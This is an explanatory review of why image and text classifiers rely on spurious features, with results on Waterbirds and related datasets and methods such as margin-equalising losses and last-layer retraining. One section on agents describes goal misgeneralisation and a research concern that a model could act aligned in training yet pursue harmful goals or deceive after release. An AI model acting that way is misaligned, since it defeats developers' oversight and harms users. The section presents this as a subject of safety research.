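# Inductive biases that make models rely on task-relevant rather than spurious features

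## Shortcuts, spurious features and inductive bias

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns labels to pictures. It is trained on labelled examples until its labels match the given ones. Training does not specify which properties of the picture the network should use. The network can therefore reach high accuracy by using properties that merely accompany the right answer in the training data, such as the grass around a cow, and then fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

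Researchers have tried to prevent such failures by changing the network's design, for example by limiting how much of the image each part can process or by requiring the network to base its prediction on a list of named properties. Many of these designs were originally meant to let humans see how a network reaches its answer. Whether they also make networks more reliable is an open question in image recognition, language modelling and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

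### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made so that they could control the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. The network has to label each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl, such as a gull, a pelican or a mallard) or as a landbird (any other species). Water scenes show ocean or lake, and land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, with the counts that Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report:

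| Group | Training images | Result of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |

A rule that labels images by background alone, "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240. Its accuracy is 100% on two groups and 0% on the other two. A rule that labels every image "landbird" is 76.8% accurate. The background predicts the type of bird more reliably on land than on water. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, calculate that 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird.

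Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single combination of label and background. The background rule averages 95% but has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that averaged 97.3% and reached 60.0% in the worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training set, and a 40% error rate on a group that size lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

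The same gap appears outside bird pictures. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the network has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. In MultiNLI, a language task, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. BERT, an early language model, scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

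Such figures are hard to compare across papers. The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so the background rule scores only 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training set, which raises the rule's score to 95%, while Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy. Results also depend on training settings. For the same ResNet-50 on the same pictures, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9% for Roder and Schweighofer, and 81.9% for LaBonte and colleagues, who balanced the two classes during training. A difference between two network designs therefore means little unless the same researchers trained both in the same way. LaBonte and colleagues also note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong.

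### Terms

Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that research communities use different terms for these failures. One of the older terms, the Clever Hans effect, refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use such shifts to distinguish task-relevant from spurious features. Let P be the training distribution, Q the later one, and y the correct label, and let the input consist of two parts, c and s. Then c is task-relevant if its relation to the label stays the same, P(c | y) = Q(c | y), and s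 is spurious if its relation to the label changes, P(s | y) ≠ Q(s | y). In Waterbirds, c is the bird and s is the background. The probability of a water background given a waterbird is 0.95 in training and 0.50 in the test set. Papers also call task-relevant features "core" or "invariant" features. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and scores well on data like the training data.

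By this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to a particular shift. A birdwatcher can reasonably use habitat as a clue to a bird's species, but habitat becomes spurious when a model has to work on pictures where the usual link between bird and habitat is weaker. Someone has to decide which shifts the model should be robust to, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

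### Why the training data leave the choice open

Without the 240 exceptions, Waterbirds has 4,555 training images in which bird and background always agree. A rule that classifies by the bird and a rule that classifies by the background give the same label on every image. Both have zero training error and would score perfectly on new images of the same kind, so more such images would not distinguish them. If training produces one rule and not the other, something other than fit to the data caused it. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure produce one rule rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

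When Roder and Schweighofer ran this experiment, leaving out the exceptions lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 74.9% to 33.4% and its overall test accuracy from 93.6% to 68.4%. A rule based only on the background would have scored 0% and 50%, so the network used both bird and background but relied heavily on the background. Methods that depend on the exceptions did no better. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO, which trains on the group with the highest error instead of on the average, and from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer on balanced data.

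The methods that still performed well were given information about where the bird is. An earlier technique that uses outlines of the birds reached 79.1%. Roder and Schweighofer's method scored 13.1 points higher. It learns to locate birds from 287 images in which people marked the bird, then pastes the birds onto other backgrounds for training. In both cases, people supplied information that the original labels lacked, namely that the bird matters and the background does not.

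A few exceptions in the training data may not stop a network from relying on a shortcut. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% of its worst group wrong at test time. Delzer and Bender explain that a network can overfit the few exceptions, in effect memorising them, and keep the shortcut for everything else. Using the background for all but the 240 exceptions fits the training set as well as any rule about birds. Consistent with this, when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, which left little time for memorising, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule alone would give.

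Training on far more varied data reduces the dependence on one small dataset, but current general-purpose models still show signs of relying on spurious features. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on Waterbirds without further training. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for SAM3 and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, which was instructed to ignore the background. CLIP and SAM3 also had low overall accuracy, at 60.0% and 64.1%, so some of their errors may come from difficulty distinguishing the two categories rather than from the backgrounds.

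### Four sources of inductive bias

Geirhos and colleagues attribute a learning system's inductive bias to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the effect of architecture with a toy task. Each training image shows a star or a moon. Stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, moons always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are also smaller. The task can therefore be solved by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. A fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. According to a footnote, the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so they respond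 to a star in the same way wherever it is.

This is the simplest case of an architecture that blocks a shortcut, but convolution does nothing against the counting rule, because the number of white pixels does not depend on where they are. The designer also had to know that location was the problem. Geirhos and colleagues add that for most architectures it is hard to work out which preferences the design introduces, and that even standard components can have unexpected effects.

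Training data belong on the list because people choose them and can change them. Adding more data of the same kind rarely removes a shortcut, but altering the data to break a particular shortcut can work. Researchers have reduced networks' reliance on surface texture this way.

The loss function measures the error that training minimises. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If the background of a bird photo already gives the right label, little error remains to push the network towards learning the bird's shape. Other loss functions can force a network to use all the available information.

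Optimisation adjusts the network's weights, normally by some form of gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that reduces the error. It tends to find simple functions. The evidence on step size, or learning rate, has changed since 2020. Geirhos and colleagues reported that large learning rates favour simple patterns shared across many examples, which would seem to encourage shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on a range of datasets that included Waterbirds and CelebA: networks trained with larger learning rates relied more on task-relevant features. They think an important part of the reason is that such networks make confident mistakes during training on exceptions to the shortcut. If that is right, the benefit should disappear when the training data contain no exceptions.

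### The same problem in agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Features that predict reward together in training can occur separately in a new setting, as a bird and its usual background can. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. One of their agents was trained on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent kept running to the right.

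"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" names two conditions that must hold before an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the paper argues that the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm favour the proxy. They may favour it because it uses simpler features or gives the agent more frequent feedback than the intended goal does.

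An agent's failure can have worse consequences than a classifier's. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but one that pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad states. Langosco and colleagues connect this to advanced AI systems, which may not pursue what the reward was meant to measure even if the reward was correct during training.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agenda on this problem, *Learning Theory*, which starts from the underdetermination argument that infinitely many functions match the training data but differ elsewhere, and inductive biases decide which one a model learns. In the worst case, a model behaves in training exactly as an aligned model would but pursues harmful goals after release. AISI therefore wants to find out which choices of optimiser or architecture make helpful behaviour more likely and which favour deception.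 The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025, funds some of this work. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its first grants include a Stanford project on more predictable optimisers, which will examine whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

### How readability could affect robustness

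A network is interpretable by design if humans can read part of its actual computation. A common example is the concept bottleneck, a layer of properties with human names, such as "webbed feet" or "hooked bill", through which the prediction must pass. Other methods explain a network after training, without changing it, by estimating what it relied on. Some produce a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to a decision, and others search for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label. Most of the research programme in AISI's *Interpretability* is of this kind, with tools such as lie detectors for models that are already trained.

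A readable design could affect robustness in three ways. The first is that the design itself might block the shortcut, as convolution blocks the location rule. Standard networks don't have to form intermediate representations that make sense to humans, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that this freedom lets the networks settle on overly simple features. If a readable design removes that freedom in a useful way, its worst-group accuracy should be higher than that of an ordinary network with the same training, even before anyone inspects its internals.

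Alternatively, a readable network may learn the same shortcut as any other and only make it easier for a person to find and remove. Worst-group accuracy would then rise only after the correction. Delzer and Bender provide some evidence that explanations can help with correction. They compared five methods for correcting ordinary image networks, with little data and very strong spurious correlations, and the methods based on explanations generally did better. The most consistent one adds training pictures that an explanation tool has altered to break the correlation. But most of the methods needed a group label for each picture, and an automatic tool that finds groups by clustering heatmaps had trouble with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also contained so few exceptions to the correlation that choosing between trained models became unreliable. Since these were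 ordinary networks, the results do not show whether a readable architecture would make the correction easier.

Some methods fall between blocking a shortcut and exposing it. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes training two classifiers, one for the label and one for the confounder, which in Waterbirds would be the background. The first classifier is penalised when its heatmap overlaps with the second's. The paper presents this as an example of interpretability improving robustness. The penalty acts during training, but only against a confounder that somebody has already identified.

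Readability may also make no difference to whether a network relies on shortcuts. A concept layer can contain a readable entry for "ocean behind the bird", and the network can base its answer on that entry. A layer without such an entry can still suffer from leakage, where information that doesn't belong to a named concept reaches the prediction through that concept's value. For example, the value for "webbed feet" may partly encode the water. Both outcomes are plausible if the training objective causes shortcuts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that it does, because a model that minimises average error may exploit any feature that lowers it, and larger scale or simple further training does not easily cure this. The paper is also cautious about how much humans can see inside a model. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many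 features, have shown promise on simple spurious features but often fail on data that differ from the training data.

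## How training chooses among predictive features

Networks trained on Waterbirds rely heavily on the background even though the bird predicts the label more reliably, so something besides reliability affects which features a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it.

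### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could vary the two properties separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the task-relevant feature and one for the shortcut. They drew each number from a bell curve centred on +μ or −μ, depending on the label, so its sign usually matches the label. A larger μ makes them match more often, and μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor, which makes the feature larger in the input but no more predictive, and spread the result across 100 input values.

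The two features are correlated, so even the statistically best classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure a trained network's shortcut bias, which is how much more closely its answers follow the shortcut than the best classifier's do.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favored the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the task-relevant feature, even if it was right less often. This bias grew as the researchers added layers. It was small in linear networks and larger in networks with a nonlinear activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its summed input.

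A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks showed the same contrast between linear and ReLU networks. In a linear network, amplifying a feature creates no bias towards it. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ is higher for features that are right more often. A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so by this formula it would outweigh a 90% feature once its amplification was about 1.24 times as large. The bias may be very slight at that point, because the formula gives only its direction. The formula was also derived from a simplified version of the ReLU network.

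In pictures, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, using each shape's colour as a feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, which may help explain why they often become shortcuts.

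The researchers then directly reduced the availability of the background in Waterbirds images by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour. Each change improved accuracy on images where the background did not match the bird. The same pattern appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

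Many researchers attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit training data with relatively simple functions. The bias is often useful, because a network could also fit the same examples with very irregular functions that would fail on new data. It causes trouble when the shortcut is the simplest rule that fits the training data.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an extreme case with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half showed one of two objects that are harder to tell apart, such as a car or a truck, and always matched the label. When the digit also always matched the label, the network relied on the digit alone and had 0% accuracy on its worst group, the images whose halves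 did not match. When the digit did not match the label on 1% or 5% of the training images, the network learned the harder feature as well.

Simplicity bias does not explain every shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that research on simplicity bias contrasts linear features with nonlinear ones, so it cannot explain why a network relies on one linear feature rather than another. They add that this research describes what networks learn early in training but does not explain why they fail to learn a more predictive feature later.

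The gradient starvation hypothesis, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses the later stage. During training, each example changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error. With cross-entropy and two classes, this error is 1/(1 + e^m), where the margin m is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The error is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007, or 75 times smaller, at a margin of 5. Images that the network already classifies with a large margin using the background therefore contribute almost nothing to further learning.

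Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) observed this pattern in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must label as toxic or harmless. Mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient from the majority of examples, where the shortcut works, quickly fell towards zero. The gradient from the minority of examples, where the shortcut fails, started high and then also decayed.

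### How a linear classifier comes to use a shortcut

A small example shows how memorising an exception can make a shortcut worthwhile. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. If we reverse the sign of every landbird's features, a positive total is always a correct answer, and the total is the example's margin.

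The task-relevant feature has size 1 and is always right. The shortcut has size 3 and is right on every training example except one, where its value is −3. That example also has a noise feature of size 3, such as an odd reflection, that occurs in no other training image.

If a linear classifier can separate the training data, many sets of weights classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches one of these, the maximum-margin classifier. Among all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest sum of squared weights.

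Without the noise feature, the weights w₁ (task-relevant) and w₂ (shortcut) must satisfy two conditions:

- ordinary examples: w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1
- the exception: w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is therefore w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the classifier does not use the shortcut.

With the noise feature, the condition for the exception becomes w₁ − 3w₂ + 3w₃ ≥ 1. The old solution still satisfies both conditions, with a sum of squares of 1, but the weights 5/14, 3/14 and 3/7 satisfy them with a sum of squares of 5/14. The shortcut is large, so a small weight on it adds a lot to the margin of the ordinary examples. That weight lowers the margin of the exception, but the weight on the noise feature offsets the loss.

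| Example | Task-relevant | Shortcut | Noise | Margin with weights (5/14, 3/14, 3/7) | Margin with weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training example | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The exception in training | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| New example where the features conflict | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2/7 | 1 |

The maximum-margin classifier classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies the new one. The new example lacks the noise that let the classifier fit the exception in training, and the shortcut's contribution of −9/14 outweighs the 5/14 from the task-relevant feature.

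Puli and colleagues prove that this happens in a family of data sets. The shortcut has size B, the task-relevant feature has size 1 and always predicts the label correctly, and all the other input values are random noise. Suppose a large training set of n examples has k exceptions to the shortcut, fewer than a tenth of the total. If the number of input values d is at least a constant times k log(3n), and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k), then the shortcut almost always contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the task-relevant feature does. The classifier then does no better than guessing on new examples where the two features conflict.

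With enough input values, a classifier can use random noise to fit the exceptions with little effect on the other examples. In the proof, the weights on the noise are a scaled sum of the exceptions' noise values. This gives each exception a margin that grows in proportion to d, the number of input values, while the effect on the other examples grows only with √d.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier in a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 300 input values and a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time. Its accuracy was 100% in training but below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The classifier had fewer parameters than training examples, whereas many studies attribute shortcuts to models with more parameters than examples.

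The result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear networks. They probably found little because their inputs contained only the two features, spread over 100 values, with no separate noise that a network could use to memorise exceptions. In the worked example, too, the linear classifier ignores the shortcut until the noise feature is added. The two papers thus describe different ways a model can come to rely on a shortcut. A nonlinear network can favour the more available feature without any such noise, and even a linear classifier can use the shortcut if it can memorise the exceptions.

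### Making the margins equal

A classifier that uses only the task-relevant feature gives every example the same margin, because that feature predicts the label equally well in each one. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for equal margins rather than the maximum margin. They prove that in their linear setting, with fewer input dimensions than training examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use only the task-relevant feature.

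Both training margins in the worked example already equal 1, so showing this requires another ordinary training example, with the same task-relevant feature and shortcut but a noise value of 1. The maximum-margin weights stay the same and give the new example a margin of 10/7, which is allowed because it is above 1. Requiring equal margins rules these weights out. The two kinds of ordinary example differ only in their noise, so the weight on the noise must be zero. With the noise ignored, the ordinary examples and the exception differ only in the shortcut, so its weight must be zero too.

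Puli and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by changing the loss function. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favors a larger margin. Their four alternative losses start to rise once the margin passes a threshold. One of them, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the network's squared output. Pezeshki and colleagues had designed it to counter gradient starvation, but Puli and colleagues show that it also works in a linear setting where the original theory does not apply.

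All four new losses improved worst-group accuracy on every dataset tested. On Waterbirds it rose from 70.8% with standard training to between 75.9% and 80.5%, and on CelebA from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These runs used group labels to choose the training settings. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.1% with standard training and between 74.5% and 78.7% with the new losses.

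The improvement is partial, and the theorem doesn't fully cover it. These networks have more parameters than training examples, so many solutions can have equal margins, including some that use the shortcut. The argument also assumes that some feature predicts the label of every training example correctly, which would not hold if some pictures were mislabelled.

### Changing the activation function, learning rate or architecture

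If the activation function contributes to simplicity bias, a different one might change which feature a network learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for activation functions. The search represents each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with the current function. An outer loop adjusts the function to improve accuracy on separate validation data, and the process repeats with a new network.

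They applied this to collages that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects and animals. Both halves predicted the label in training. A network with ReLUs learned only the digit and did no better than chance, 10%, when it had to rely on the photograph. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely more on them, and one optimised for the digits had the opposite effect. Teney and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not inevitably produce simplicity bias.

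The method did not remove the shortcut, however. Accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on data in which only the photograph predicted the label, and with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search also needed validation data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know which feature was intended. On ordinary image classification tasks, the learned functions were barely better than ReLUs.

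Large learning rates require no such knowledge. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large rates to confident mistakes, which they trace to the size of the network's outputs. Large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut.

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a network follows the background on Waterbirds, with a margin of 2 on the ordinary images and −2 on the exceptions. The exceptions, 5% of the images, then account for about 47% of the total loss. If all the outputs double, their share rises to about 92%, which affects training almost as if the exceptions had been given extra weight. In the experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation was closely related to the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

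Puli and colleagues explain a similar effect differently. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, altered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable, which keeps it from maximising the margins. In their best run, the loss was about the same on the exceptions and the other examples. The two explanations may describe different stages of training, since confident early mistakes could lead to more equal margins later.

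*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) tested different learning rates after adding a small white square to every training image. The square's position always revealed the class, so the data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. Larger learning rates widened the gap in accuracy between test images with and without the square, so the networks relied more on the shortcut. The result fits the explanation of Barsbey and colleagues, which depends on exceptions, although Suhail and colleagues attribute it to fast training, which favours patterns that are easy to learn.

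They also compared three architectures. Convolutional networks relied on the white square least, multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) relied on it more, and vision transformers relied on it most. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others. It usually receives a positional encoding, which tells it where each patch was. Without this encoding, the transformers' reliance on the square was much closer to that of the convolutional networks. (This is based on the paper's results and conclusion, but its abstract states the opposite.) The shortcut was a position, so an architecture that receives positions directly could easily use it. The ranking might be different for a shortcut based on colour or texture.

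### Simplicity as cause and cure

*OccamNets*, by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, introduces networks designed to be more robust by favouring simple solutions. An OccamNet uses only as many layers as it needs for a given image and favours predictions based on few image locations, but it can learn more complex solutions if necessary. In the paper's tests, OccamNets matched or outperformed leading methods for reducing dataset bias that used ordinary architectures, and combining OccamNets with those methods improved results further.

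Simplicity bias can lead to shortcuts or avoid them, depending on how simplicity is measured. In the worked example, preferring a small sum of squared weights favors the maximum-margin classifier, which uses all three features and relies on the shortcut. Preferring fewer features favors the weights (1, 0, 0), which use only the first feature and avoid the shortcut.

Limiting the number of image locations a network uses has a similar effect on pictures. Hermann and colleagues found that a feature becomes more available when it covers more pixels. But penalizing a network for each location it uses favours a small bird over a large background. The same penalty could also favour a compact shortcut, such as the metal token on a hospital's X-rays, over signs of disease that are spread across the lungs.

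Limiting depth could also either reduce or increase reliance on shortcuts. Deeper networks have been found to have more shortcut bias, which suggests that a limit should help. But in the two-part images of Kirichenko and colleagues, the shortcut was a digit that a linear classifier could recognise, so a network that stopped at the earliest possible layer would have even less reason to learn about cars and trucks. A preference for simplicity therefore protects against a shortcut only if the designer has chosen a measure by which the task-relevant feature is simpler.

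### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds pictured on land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the Waterbirds dataset and then evaluated them on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
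|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on data with no exceptions and did very badly on ordinary test images. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. It had learned the task-relevant features but gave too much weight to the background when both were present.

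The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier that combines the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replace only this layer, training a new one on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. It rose less on language tasks, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

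The networks for Waterbirds had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned much about birds' appearance beforehand. The networks for the two-part images started from random weights, so they had no earlier training to draw on. When the digit always matched the label, the network's predictions had 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new linear classifier could still recover the task-relevant feature from the network's internal activity if that feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck. A sufficiently strong and simple shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning a difficult feature well.

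The method also needs data in which the shortcut fails, which is why it did so badly in the experiment by Roder and Schweighofer in which the shortcut always held. Useful features may be present, but without examples where the shortcut fails, training does not push the last layer to rely on them.

Retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on a few hundred images with group labels can already correct how the network weights its features automatically. If that weighting is the main problem, a person who could read the features might also correct the weights by hand. To offer an advantage, a readable design would have to give better results than last-layer retraining, or similar results with less information.

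### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning it estimates the probability of each label given the image, p(y | x). A generative classifier instead estimates the probability of the image given each label, p(x | y), multiplies it by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest result. To estimate the probability of a whole image, the model has to represent the bird as well as the background, so it cannot stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

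Li and colleagues built such classifiers for images from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image, they add noise to it and have the model remove it, once given the label "waterbird" and once given the label "landbird". They repeat this with different noise and choose the label with the lower average error. For text, they put the label before the first word and measure how well a language model predicts the words that follow.

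All the models started from random weights, and the researchers chose the training settings without using group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4% for the generative classifier and 32.2% for a standard one. The 32.2% is far below the results for pretrained networks, so only the difference between the two classifiers is informative. On Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, accuracy on slides from a new hospital rose from 78.3% to 90.8% with the generative classifier. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

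Li and colleagues tested several explanations for why generative classifiers do better. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone was probably not the reason. On CivilComments, the same architecture had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% when trained as a discriminative classifier and 61.4% when trained as a generative one. Training the discriminative version to also predict the text made no difference. The generative classifier's gradients stayed about equally large for majority and minority examples throughout training, as expected if it avoids gradient starvation.

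In simulations with linear models, the generative method's advantage depended on how much the task-relevant feature varied within each class. When the feature varied little, the method gave almost no weight to the shortcut. When the researchers made the feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on all the test data.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion for text and artificial data. They compared a small discriminative network with a generative one of almost the same size, on data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The discriminative network had better average and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large training sets. The generative network's performance fell to near random as the researchers added noise features, perhaps because it had to model these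 as well.

In another test, Kasa and colleagues rewrote film reviews in modern slang or Shakespearean English, so that style predicted whether a review was positive. When style matched the label 90% of the time in training, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative version of GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT. They explain that a generative model has to learn everything that goes with a label, including the style, while a discriminative model can ignore whatever it does not need.

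The two papers also report conflicting results on CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues found that generative GPT-2 models had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size they tried. BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than their training objective, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Li and colleagues, who used a single architecture. The two groups also used different measures to decide which version of each model to keep. The evidence therefore does not show that generative classifiers are generally more robust on text. They have a clear advantage on images when trained from scratch, but Li and colleagues consider diffusion classifiers currently too slow for practical use.

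### Pretraining

Most networks in this field do not start from random weights. Researchers first train them on a large general collection of images, then continue on the smaller dataset, a step called fine-tuning. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, measured how much the first step matters. They fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds after pretraining on either ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, or ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million. Worst-group accuracy was:

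| Architecture | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tiny | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Vision transformer, small | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer, base | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional network, 50 layers | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional network, 101 layers | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional network, 50 wider layers | 60.3% | 80.5% |

Pretraining the base transformer on ImageNet-21k instead of the smaller ImageNet-1k doubled its worst-group accuracy. The two pretraining procedures also altered the images in different ways, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference. The transformers did worse than all the convolutional networks after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, but the small and base transformers did better than all of them after ImageNet-21k. A ranking of architectures from one pretraining collection may therefore not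 hold for another.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that well-pretrained transformers generalise better from the few training examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. They found high error rates when such examples were scarce, which supports this. Robustness also dropped sharply when they let each image patch exchange information only with nearby patches, so restricting how much of an image a network can combine does not always help.

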